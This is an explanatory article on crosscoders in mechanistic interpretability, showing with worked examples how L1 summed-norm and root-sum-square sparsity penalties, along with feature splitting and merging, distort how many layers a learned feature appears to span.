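# How sparsity penalties distort the number of layers a crosscoder feature appears to span

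## What a crosscoder is and how its features are said to span layers

A crosscoder learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, from a neural network's internal activity at many layers at once. It also learns a strength for each feature at each layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes from its internal parts, often use these strengths to judge where a feature appears, peaks and fades. But training adjusts the strengths to optimize an objective, and the original crosscoder objective penalizes every one of them.

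### Sparse dictionaries for a single layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes both modules as reading from a shared vector, the residual stream, and writing their results back into it. Because these results are added to the stream, what layer 3 writes can still be there at layer 15 unless something cancels it, so it makes sense to ask how many layers a feature spans. The activation at a layer is the value of the residual stream for one token at that point in the stack.

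Individual coordinates of an activation seldom mean much by themselves. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions at one layer. Its encoder turns the activation $a$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors:

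$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each unit $i$ of the dictionary is a latent, with one activation $f_i$ per token and one decoder vector $d_i$. Researchers often use "feature" for both the latent and the thing in the network that it stands for. These need not match one to one, so we call the thing in the network a concept.

The dictionary has to hold far more vectors than the activation has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this condition essential because superposition would pack in more features than dimensions. But with that many vectors, the same activation can be reconstructed exactly in infinitely many ways, nearly all of them meaningless. Sparsity narrows the choice because training favours dictionaries that explain each token with few latents, on the assumption that only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

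Sparsity can be measured by L0, the number of latents active on a token (usually averaged over many tokens), or by L1, the sum of the activations. If four latents have activations 3, 0, 0.5 and 0, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but it changes in whole-number jumps, so it gives gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the dictionary, no slope to follow. They usually add L1 to the loss instead, multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets the weight of sparsity against accurate reconstruction. This penalty also shrinks the activations that the dictionary keeps, because L1 grows with the size of each activation, while L0 counts weak and strong latents equally.

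Another problem with using L1 alone is that halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Practitioners can prevent this by fixing the length (the L2 norm) of each decoder vector at 1, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. The two methods are nearly equivalent for an SAE, but fixing the length at every layer of a crosscoder would erase the differences in a feature's strength across layers, which people want to measure. The original crosscoder design uses the second method.

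### From one layer to many

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, partly because separate SAEs count a feature again at each layer where it persists. In their example, two features persist over five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into a third along the way. Separate SAEs would produce 13 features, most of them joined by causal links that only connect a feature to itself one layer later, whereas an ideal crosscoder would produce three.

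A crosscoder encodes the activations of several layers into one shared code and reconstructs every one of them from it. Write $a^l$ for the activation at layer $l$, out of $L$ layers. The encoder has a separate weight matrix for each layer and adds up their contributions before applying ReLU, which sets negative values to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, a^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

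The decoder has a separate set of vectors for each layer, but the activations $f_i$ are common to all of them:

$$\hat a^{l} = b_{\text{dec}}^{l} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,l}$$

A latent in an 18-layer crosscoder thus has one activation per token and eighteen decoder vectors. The loss combines the squared reconstruction errors with the sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| a^{l} - \hat a^{l} \big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| d_i^{\,l} \big\|$$

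Lindsey and colleagues printed this loss without λ, although they trained with a fixed coefficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes λ in the loss.

This version is acausal: a latent may read from layer 18 and write to layer 1, even though information in the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. In the weakly causal design that Lindsey and colleagues tried, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads one layer, but predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The "layers" can also be points within a layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies an acausal crosscoder to 17 points before and after the attention and MLP modules of a small story-writing model, and enforces sparsity with BatchTopK,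 which keeps only the highest-scoring activations in a batch.

The penalty in the loss above multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's decoder norms over layers, so it is called the summed-norm penalty. An alternative, the root-sum-square penalty, multiplies the activation by the norm of the latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. At equal activation, a latent with decoder norm 1 at all 18 layers gets a summed-norm penalty 18 times as large as a latent with decoder norm 1 at a single layer. Under the root-sum-square penalty, the ratio is only about 4.2 (the square root of 18).

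Lindsey and colleagues used the summed-norm penalty in all their experiments. They noted that the root-sum-square version gives a more efficient trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 across the whole model, and that it may be preferable when finding layer-specific or model-specific features is not important. The choice of penalty therefore partly determines what kind of latents the crosscoder learns.

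### How to read a depth profile

Latent $i$ adds the vector $f_i\, d_i^{\,l}$ to the reconstruction of layer $l$. The activation $f_i$ is the same at every layer, so the latent contributes more at layer 9 than at layer 4 only if its decoder vector $d_i^{\,l}$ is longer at layer 9. The lengths of the decoder vectors across layers form the latent's depth profile. Only the relative lengths matter, because scaling up all the decoder vectors and scaling down the activations by the same factor gives the same reconstruction. Dividing each length by the largest removes this ambiguity and sets the peak to 1. On this scale, a three-layer profile of 0.1, 1, 0.2 looks local, while 0.8, 1, 0.9 looks like a feature that spans every layer.

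### The 2024 findings

The claim that many features span much of a network comes from an experiment in the Anthropic note, a preliminary research update published in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model, and 18 separate SAEs for comparison. They first normalised each layer's activations separately so that the layers would contribute comparably to the loss. The decoder norms in their profiles therefore measure a feature's strength relative to each layer's scale.

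With the same total number of dictionary features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. The authors inferred that layers contain a good deal of redundant, linearly correlated structure. This seems right, since sharing latents across layers would help little if the layers had nothing in common. But the lower loss does not show how many layers a particular latent spans. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder was also about half as efficient as the SAEs in reaching the same loss.

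The team plotted decoder norms across layers for 50 randomly sampled latents, which they described as representative of the full collection, rescaling each latent's maximum to 1. Most latents peaked at a particular layer and decayed in earlier and later ones. The decay was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents kept substantial norm across most or even all layers. These descriptions are based on the plot, and the team gave no numbers for "many" or "substantial".

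Another experiment in the note, which confined each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers, points the same way. If nearly all concepts fitted within, say, five layers, the loss should have stopped improving at about $K = 5$. Instead it changed fairly evenly as the window grew from one layer to the full depth, with no obvious bend. This check is useful because it does not involve reading norms off a plot, though the loss contains the same penalty. There is also some support from outside the crosscoder literature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* cites Balagansky and colleagues, who found that most features in the residual stream remain relatively unchanged across layers.

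A profile shows only the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, but their directions can also change across layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. The pattern varied a great deal between latents. One example they chose kept a fairly steady direction wherever it had appreciable norm, while another persisted through the whole model as its direction changed rapidly.

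They took the drift as a sign that residual connections do not simply carry these features forward, since a vector that no layer changes would keep its direction. In a separate crosscoder trained on activations before and after an MLP, the shared latents' directions on the two sides had a weak positive correlation on average. They suggested that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction.

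Some of the drift may come from training, which fits each decoder vector to whatever tends to accompany the latent's activation at that layer. If what usually occurs alongside a concept changes with depth, the fitted direction can change even when the concept's own direction does not. It is unclear how much of the observed drift comes from this.

Drift also affects what counts as "the same feature." *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains one ordinary SAE on the activations of every layer, so each latent has a single direction but may be active at only some layers. A crosscoder latent instead has a single activation and may have a different direction at every layer. If a concept's direction rotated steadily with depth, it could appear as several features that each span a few layers in the multi-layer SAE, but as one feature that spans many layers in the crosscoder,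 even though the network is the same.

Lindsey and colleagues were careful about interpreting gradual profiles. One motive for building crosscoders was cross-layer superposition, the idea that several layers jointly represent a feature, each computing part of it roughly in parallel. A latent whose norm builds up over layers 5 to 9 looks like an example, but they pointed out that one layer might produce the whole feature and the next merely amplify it. They said that interpreting such profiles with confidence would take more research, ideally circuit analysis (tracing which parts of the network affect which others). Both explanations assume that the profile matches the feature's actual strength at each layer of the network. Training could also have shaped the profile.

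### Three meanings of "spans many layers"

"This feature spans many layers" can mean three things. It can mean that the latent has appreciable decoder norm at many layers (decoder span), which is what a depth profile shows. It can mean that the latent's activation depends on the activations of many layers (encoder span). Or it can mean that someone could recover the concept from the activations of many layers, regardless of the crosscoder's weights (presence).

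An idealised illustration, with invented numbers, shows how these come apart. Suppose the concept "this text is in French" adds a vector of length 0.2 to layer 1 and of length 1 to layers 2 and 3 whenever it applies, with no noise and no other concept in the way. One latent stands for it:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the concept in the network | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
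| Latent's encoder weight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent's decoder norm | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The decoder span is two layers and the encoder span is one. The concept is present at all three layers, since a threshold of 0.1 along the right direction at layer 1 would identify French text without error.

This latent reconstructs layers 2 and 3 perfectly and layer 1 with a squared error of 0.04. Under a sparsity penalty, leaving that error can give a lower total loss than correcting it. Because layers 2 and 3 carry the same information, a latent that read only layer 3, or gave half the weight to each, would have the same activations, decoder and loss. The loss contains no term for encoder weights, so the decoder profile here doesn't show which layer the latent reads.

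CLT latents are designed so that they read at one layer and can write to later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures what fraction of each latent's decoder norm falls in layers after the one it reads, using two public CLTs for the small language models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The fraction is generally above 0.8. The main exception is a group of latents in late layers whose encoders line up with a single MLP neuron, for which the fraction is around 0.5.

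Latents in an acausal crosscoder can read from every layer they write to, but they apparently read from fewer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of several language models and found that decoder norms were spread almost evenly over the eight. However, a test that set one layer's input to zero at a time suggested that a latent's activation depended on only about two layers on average.

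A concept can also be present where its latent's decoder norm is close to zero. The clearest evidence comes from crosscoders that compare two models instead of many layers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined latents with almost no decoder norm for a base model and a large one for its chat-tuned version. Under an L1 penalty, the base model's activations also contained the concept for most of these latents, so it was not safe to infer from the norms that chat-tuning had created it.

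### Evidence about the network or about the training

The 2024 profiles directly show decoder span, but readers usually want to know about the network itself. Barez and colleagues, for instance, write that crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from features that later computation actively modifies. This claim is about the network, and is close to a claim about presence.

Circuit analysis relies on the same inference. Lindsey and colleagues described how a researcher could trace the cause of a latent at layer 10 directly to a latent that reads layer 1 and writes to layer 10, skipping the layers in between. They warned that this causal account likely differs from the underlying model's. If the earlier latent's wide span is partly a product of training, the shortcut may skip layers that contributed to the computation.

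Depth profiles are open to doubt because the norms that make them up also appear in the loss's penalty term, each multiplied by λ. Suppose a researcher trains two crosscoders on identical activations with different values of λ, and the latent for some concept covers twelve layers in one and seven in the other. The network was the same both times, so the difference has to come from how the crosscoders were trained. In practice, random initialisation makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained from different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features.

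A feature could appear to span too few layers or too many. A penalty that removes weak layers makes a concept look more local than it is. A decoder that writes to layers the latent never reads can make all those layers seem to have helped detect the concept.

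## How an L1 penalty removes weak layers from a profile

The summed-norm penalty can drive a latent's decoder vector to zero at a layer where the concept is present but weak, because a nonzero vector there would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it would add to the penalty. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

### A calculation for one latent

This calculation is an idealised illustration, not a published result. Suppose that one latent stands for one concept and that nothing else is active. Whenever the concept occurs, the latent has activation 1 and the concept adds a vector of length $s_l$ to layer $l$. The best decoder vector points in the same direction as the concept's vector, because turning it away would increase the error without reducing the penalty. Training therefore only has to find its length, $n_l$. On a token where the concept occurs, layer $l$ adds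 this much to the loss:

$$(s_l - n_l)^2 + \lambda\, n_l$$

Each layer's term contains only its own norm, so each layer has its own minimum. The derivative is zero at $n_l = s_l - \lambda/2$. A length can't be negative, so if $s_l$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best length is zero:

$$n_l = \max\!\big(s_l - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\big)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Every layer's decoder norm shrinks by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, and a layer whose norm $s_l$ starts below that ends at exactly zero. Adding a small length $\epsilon$ to a decoder vector of length zero lowers the squared error by about $2 s_l \epsilon$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\epsilon$. If $2 s_l$ is less than $\lambda$, the total loss rises, so the norm stays at zero.

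Take a concept that peaks in the middle of a five-layer network, and let λ be 0.5, so that each layer loses 0.25:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Decoder norm, summed-norm penalty | 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 |
| The same norms with the peak set to 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Decoder norm, root-sum-square penalty | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
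| The same norms with the peak set to 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The concept is present at five layers, but the summed-norm profile shows only three. The penalty also makes the weaker layers that remain look weaker relative to the peak. Layers 2 and 4 have 60% of the peak strength in the network but only 47% in the profile, because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, which is a larger share of a small number than of a large one. In this simple case, the penalty can narrow a profile but cannot widen it.

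A larger λ narrows the profile more. Layers 1 and 5 disappear once λ reaches 0.4, layers 2 and 4 once it reaches 1.2, and the whole latent once it reaches 2. The profile therefore spans five layers when λ is 0.3, three when it is 0.5, and one when it is 1.5.

A feature's apparent span also depends on the concept's overall strength, which matters when researchers compare latents within one crosscoder. Halving every strength in the example while keeping λ at 0.5 changes the rescaled profile to (0, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0), which looks almost like a single-layer feature. Doubling every strength instead gives (0.09, 0.54, 1, 0.54, 0.09), which still reaches all five layers. The original, halved and doubled concepts are spread over depth in the same way, but the weakest looks the most local.

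An L1 penalty can change how a feature is classified without removing any layer from its profile. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change that compares conditions instead of layers, counts a feature as shared if its largest decoder norm is at most four times its smallest. A feature with strengths of 1 and 0.3 in two conditions therefore counts as shared. An L1 penalty with λ at 0.2 would reduce these strengths to 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5, and the feature would count as specific to one condition. *ChronoLens* avoids the L1 penalty for this reason.

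Soft thresholding can't have produced the wide profiles that Lindsey and colleagues found with summed norms. If it were the only distortion, the concepts would span at least as many layers as the plots showed.

### How the root-sum-square penalty differs

With the root-sum-square penalty, minimising the loss for the same latent gives

$$n_l = s_l \cdot \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\lVert s\rVert},\; 0\Big), \qquad \lVert s\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_l s_l^2}$$

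In the example, $\lVert s\rVert$ is about 1.34, so this penalty multiplies all five strengths by about 0.81. The latent shrinks but its profile keeps its shape. A λ large enough to remove one layer (about 2.7 here) removes all five.

The two penalties differ in how fast they rise when a latent starts writing to an unused layer. Under summed norms, the penalty rises by λ per unit of norm, however large the norm already is. Under the root-sum-square penalty, the rate is $\lambda n_l / \lVert n\rVert$, where $\lVert n\rVert$ is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined together. This rate is zero when $n_l$ is zero, provided that the latent already writes to another layer, so a layer where the concept is faint still gets a small norm. Minder and colleagues plotted the gradients of both penalties for a latent with two decoder vectors, and the summed version drove one of the norms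 to zero much more quickly.

Both results are familiar from statistics. The lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which shrinks them all and sets some to zero. The group lasso sorts the coefficients into groups and penalises the sum of the groups' L2 norms, so it keeps or removes each group as a whole. Fitting a crosscoder's decoder with the activations held fixed is a regression of this kind. Under summed norms, a latent's coefficients at each layer form a separate group, so the penalty can remove the latent from one layer and keep it in the others. The root-sum-square penalty puts all of a latent's decoder vectors in one group, so it can only remove the entire latent.

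Lindsey and colleagues say they chose summed norms partly so they could compare the crosscoder's loss with the total loss of separate SAEs. In the example above, five separate SAEs that reconstructed the concept perfectly would incur penalties adding up to 2.6λ, and so would a crosscoder latent with summed norms. Under the root-sum-square penalty, the latent would incur only 1.34λ, so the crosscoder would get a lower loss simply for spreading its features across layers.

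Their other reason was that, when they compared two models, summed norms gave both shared and model-specific latents, while the root-sum-square version tended to give only shared ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also state that summing the norms separately encourages exclusive features and that a joint norm does not produce them. This is an advantage if the exclusive latents reflect real differences, but summed norms can also make a shared concept look exclusive. With λ at 0.5, a concept with strength 1 in one place and 0.2 in another gets a latent that writes only to the first.

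The example also helps explain their remark that the root-sum-square version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 across the whole model. The concept uses one active latent under either penalty, but the remaining squared error is about 0.27 with summed norms and about 0.06 with the root-sum-square penalty. Lowering λ would reduce the error under summed norms, but it would also let more weak latents stay active, which raises L0.

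A root-sum-square profile can also be misleading, because a decoder vector can pick up other concepts that happen to occur at the same time as the latent's own. A penalty on summed norms removes many of these small contributions, along with faint traces of the concept itself. The root-sum-square penalty leaves both in place, so a low but non-zero norm is weak evidence that the concept is present.

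### A direct comparison on two layers

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders with each penalty on layers 12 and 16 of a language model. They called a latent exclusive to one layer if more than 90% of its combined decoder norm was there. The root-sum-square crosscoders had no exclusive latents at any setting. The summed-norm crosscoders did:

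| λ | L0, summed norms | L0, root-sum-square | Exclusive to layer 12, summed norms | Exclusive to layer 16, summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 3,045 | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 1,004 | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | 63 | 104 | 0.02% | 1.1% |

A weak penalty probably doesn't explain the lack of exclusive latents in the root-sum-square crosscoders, even though they had more active latents at the same λ. The one with an L0 of 104 had no exclusive latents, while 7% of latents were exclusive to layer 16 in a summed-norm crosscoder with an L0 of 620. Delisle and Tan also trained on pairs of identical inputs, and neither penalty gave any exclusive latents. The calculation predicts this because it subtracts equal amounts from equal strengths.

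Exclusive latents became rarer as λ rose, which the one-latent calculation does not predict. For a single latent, a higher λ should remove the weaker layer first, so exclusive latents should become more common until the penalty begins to remove whole latents. Perhaps a strong penalty leaves so few latents in use that most of them help to reconstruct both layers. Or latents that stop firing may keep whatever balance of norms they had, since an inactive latent incurs no penalty. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Delisle and Tan used a single random seed. Their results support the claim that the choice of penalty decides whether exclusive latents appear at all, but also show that the one-latent calculation can't predict how many there will be.

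### When activations vary in strength

Real latents don't have an activation of 1 every time they fire. Suppose the activation is $f$ and the concept adds a vector of length $f s_l$ to layer $l$. Averaged over all tokens, the layer's share of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,(s_l - n_l)^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[f]\, n_l$$

and the amount that each layer loses becomes

$$\frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{2\, \mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

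The amount of norm each layer loses depends on how much the latent's activation varies, but not on how often it fires. If the concept becomes twice as common, both averages double and their ratio stays the same. But if the activation in the five-layer example is 0.2 half the time and 1.8 the other half, its average when active is still 1, while the average of its square rises to 1.64. Each layer then loses about 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the two outer layers keep a norm of about 0.05 instead of dropping to zero.

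This formula leaves out the decoder bias, the constant vector that a crosscoder adds to its reconstruction of each layer. The bias can absorb the concept's average contribution, which replaces $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ in the formula with the variance of $f$. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with activation 1, each layer then loses $\lambda / (2(1-p))$, so more common concepts lose more. Compared with the formula without a bias, the loss is about 1% larger for a concept that occurs on one token in a hundred and twice as large for one that occurs on half of all tokens.

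Shrinking a latent's activation and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty, because the penalty multiplies the activation by the decoder norms. If the activation in the five-layer example is 0.5 instead of 1, perfect reconstruction requires decoder norms of (0.4, 1.2, 2, 1.2, 0.4). The penalty lowers each norm by 0.5, stopping at zero, which leaves (0, 0.7, 1.5, 0.7, 0), twice the earlier profile.

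In an SAE with unit-length decoder vectors, the L1 penalty can only shrink activations. A crosscoder feature has one activation shared across layers, so shrinking it would weaken every layer in the same proportion and leave the depth profile's shape unchanged. But the penalty also subtracts the same amount from strong and weak layers, which changes their proportions and therefore the profile. The shared activation can't produce that change, so this part of the shrinkage has to appear in the decoder norms.

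### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest simplification is the assumption that only one latent is active. In a trained crosscoder, dozens or hundreds may be active on the same token, and their decoder vectors overlap. If another latent already reconstructs part of the concept at layer 5, the first latent's contribution there reduces the reconstruction error less, and its norm at that layer may fall to zero at a lower λ than the formula gives. The true strength $s_l$ would then poorly predict what the penalty removes, because that depends on how much of the concept other latents leave unexplained.

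The calculation also assumes that the latent has the right activation on every token, but a real encoder estimates that activation from noisy model activations. Random noise in the estimate lowers the fitted decoder norms even without a penalty, which statisticians call regression dilution. If the noise is unrelated to any particular layer, it lowers all the norms in the same proportion and doesn't change the profile. The penalty also affects the encoder, and may keep the latent from activating on the concept's weakest occurrences. Those occurrences would then no longer affect the decoder, which would change the averages in the formula.

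Finally, training may stop before it reaches the minimum. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so a norm that should be zero may stay slightly above it. This is one reason researchers use cut-offs such as 10% rather than looking for exact zeros. Rare latents get fewer updates and may stop further from their minimum than common ones.

The effect of λ depends on how a researcher sets up the loss. If the error is averaged over the $d$ dimensions of the activation instead of summed, the same λ removes $d$ times as much. Rescaling the activations also changes the strengths that λ acts on. The same λ may therefore correspond to very different cutoffs in two papers.

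### Evidence from single-layer autoencoders

Interpretability researchers first studied this kind of shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result for a single feature. With an L1 coefficient $c$ and an error averaged over $d$ dimensions, a feature of true strength $g$ gets an activation of $g - cd/2$, and training eliminates any feature weaker than $cd/2$. They noted the similarity to the lasso. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also traces the effect to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties.

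They then trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers and over 99% in the last. To find out which features had shrunk, they retrained the decoders without the sparsity penalty and measured how much each feature grew, concentrating on layer 5.

Wright and Sharkey's results only partly fit the theory. If every feature loses the same amount, weak features should need the largest proportional correction, and they did (the correlation between the logarithm of a feature's strength and its scaling factor was −0.71). The amount added back should not depend on strength, and that correlation was close to zero (−0.08), though it rose to 0.38 when Wright and Sharkey controlled for how often features fired. They had also expected frequency not to matter, but features that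 fired more often needed considerably more scaling up (a correlation of 0.79). They concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses weak but frequent features.

They had left out bias terms. Including the decoder bias makes common features shrink more, but for most frequencies the difference is probably too small to explain such a strong correlation. Fewer training updates for rare features might explain some of it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same pattern holds in crosscoders. If it does, common concepts would lose more of their weak layers than rare ones, and a comparison of their profiles would partly reflect how often the concepts occur.

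*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) isolates the effect of the penalty more directly, using a test proposed by Gao and colleagues. The test keeps the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and re-optimises only the activation sizes. For an L1 SAE, the activations grew by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the gap in reconstruction. For an SAE trained with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and has no L1 penalty, the same procedure improved reconstruction slightly but left the average activation size unchanged. So the shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, not from sparse dictionaries in general.

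### What replaced L1 in autoencoders

An L1 penalty in an SAE affects both which latents are active and how strongly they activate. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that the penalty is needed only for selecting the active latents, and that its effect on their strength is an unwanted bias. A Gated SAE therefore splits the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are active and is subject to the L1 penalty. The other estimates how strongly they activate and is shielded from the penalty as far as possible.

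Other researchers kept a single encoder and changed the penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on chess and Othello models, mentions two attempts to find a penalty that suppresses features less. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and leave values above it unchanged. Their training penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations. TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly.

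Some crosscoder papers now use BatchTopK because L1 can cause shrinkage. They include *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a method for detecting the effects of narrow fine-tuning, and *ChronoLens*.

However, replacing L1 with TopK can make latents less reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on eight language models and checked whether the 50 most important latents from one training run reappeared in runs with other random seeds. With an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of them did, compared with a range of 5.5% (GPT-2) to 90% (Gemma-2-9B) with TopK. In many of these models, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the variance in the activations, and TopK can reconstruct it equally well from many different sets of latents. An L1 penalty favours latents that point along that direction because they can reconstruct it with smaller activations.

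## Feature splitting, merging and dictionary size

The calculations so far apply when each concept has one latent. A crosscoder can also divide a concept among several latents that each cover a few layers, which makes the concept appear to span fewer layers than it does. Or it can use one latent for different concepts at different depths, which makes each concept appear to span more layers. Which of these happens depends on the sparsity rule and the dictionary size.

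### One wide latent or several narrow ones

The following comparison is an idealised illustration. Suppose a concept has strength 1 at each of eight layers, and that latents have activation 1 whenever it occurs. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore shrinkage and let every arrangement reconstruct the concept perfectly. The table gives the sparsity cost on one token, in units of λ for the two penalties:

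| Latents for the concept | Summed norms | Root-sum-square | Count of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, covering eight layers | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Two, covering four layers each | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Four, covering two layers each | 8 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Eight, covering one layer each | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Summed norms give every arrangement the same penalty. The root-sum-square penalty is almost three times as large for eight narrow latents as for one wide latent, and a count of active latents is eight times as large, so both favour the wide latent. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a counting rule for cross-layer transcoders. The rule pools the latents of all layers and keeps those with the highest scores, so a latent counts once however many later layers it writes to.

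The tie under summed norms holds even when the concept's strength varies across layers. Replacing any latent in a summed-norm crosscoder with eight copies that have the same encoder weights, each keeping the decoder vector for just one layer, leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues make a related point when they say that their loss in effect measures the sparsity of feature-layer pairs rather than of features.

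Each of the eight copies also has its own activation, so together they can fit variation that the original latent can't. If the concept is strong at layer 3 on one token and at layer 6 on another, a single latent has to use the same profile across layers for both tokens. Separate latents can match the concept's strength at each layer independently, which reduces the error. So with an unlimited dictionary, a summed-norm crosscoder could reach its lowest possible loss using only single-layer latents, even if every concept in the network spanned all the layers.

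This makes the wide profiles from 2024 more puzzling, because Lindsey and colleagues used summed norms, so the penalty can't have rewarded those latents for being wide. One likely reason for the wide profiles is the limited number of latents. Another is that a latent that starts wide might stay wide during training, since splitting it into identical copies wouldn't lower the loss.

### When one latent covers two concepts

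A rule that favours wide latents can also merge distinct concepts. Suppose an early-layer concept occurs on 100 tokens, and a late-layer concept occurs on 80 of those tokens and nowhere else. Each concept adds a vector of length 1 to its own layer. Two separate latents would reconstruct both concepts perfectly and activate 180 times in total.

A merged latent has 100 activations. If it writes at full strength to both layers, it wrongly adds the late concept on 20 tokens, for a squared error of 20. Training can do a little better by lowering the late decoder norm to 0.8. That leaves an error of 12.8 on those 20 tokens and adds 3.2 on the other 80, or 16 in total. Ignoring shrinkage again, merging has these effects:

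| | Two latents | One merged latent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| Summed-norm penalty | 180λ | 180λ | 0 |
| Root-sum-square penalty | 180λ | 128λ | −52λ |
| Active latents, added over tokens | 180 | 100 | −80 |

With summed norms, merging adds error without reducing the penalty. With the root-sum-square penalty, merging lowers the total loss once λ is above about 0.31, or about 0.36 if the calculation includes shrinkage. Under a fixed budget of active latents, merging frees 80 activations, and it reduces total error if other latents can use them to remove more than 0.2 of squared error per activation.

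The merged latent's profile is 1 at the early layer and 0.8 at the late one. The 0.8 is the share of the early concept's tokens on which the late concept also occurred, and the late concept was as strong as the early one. The profile therefore looks like a single feature that persists and fades slightly, even though nothing in the network persisted between the two layers. A decoder norm can thus reflect how often two concepts occur together instead of how strongly one of them is present.

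These figures assume that the merged latent has the same activation on all 100 tokens. An acausal crosscoder could read both layers and activate more strongly on the 80 tokens where both concepts occur, which would cut the error to about 9.4. This would lower the λ at which merging starts to reduce the total loss under the root-sum-square penalty. Merging still has no advantage under summed norms, because two single-layer copies of the merged latent could always match its loss and then be adjusted separately to reduce the reconstruction error.

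Some evidence of this sort of merging comes from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties can make a CLT represent a multi-step computation as a single step. A longer post on the same work describes a hand-built network with two MLP layers that computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer computes intermediate results, and a single neuron in the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it activated no second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's answer directly.

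The second layer computes a new result from the first layer's output. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the network, which confirms this. Yet someone reading those latents' decoder norms would conclude that their features spanned both layers. This is a clear case of merging, though in a toy network with only 16 possible inputs, where a lookup table is unusually easy to learn.

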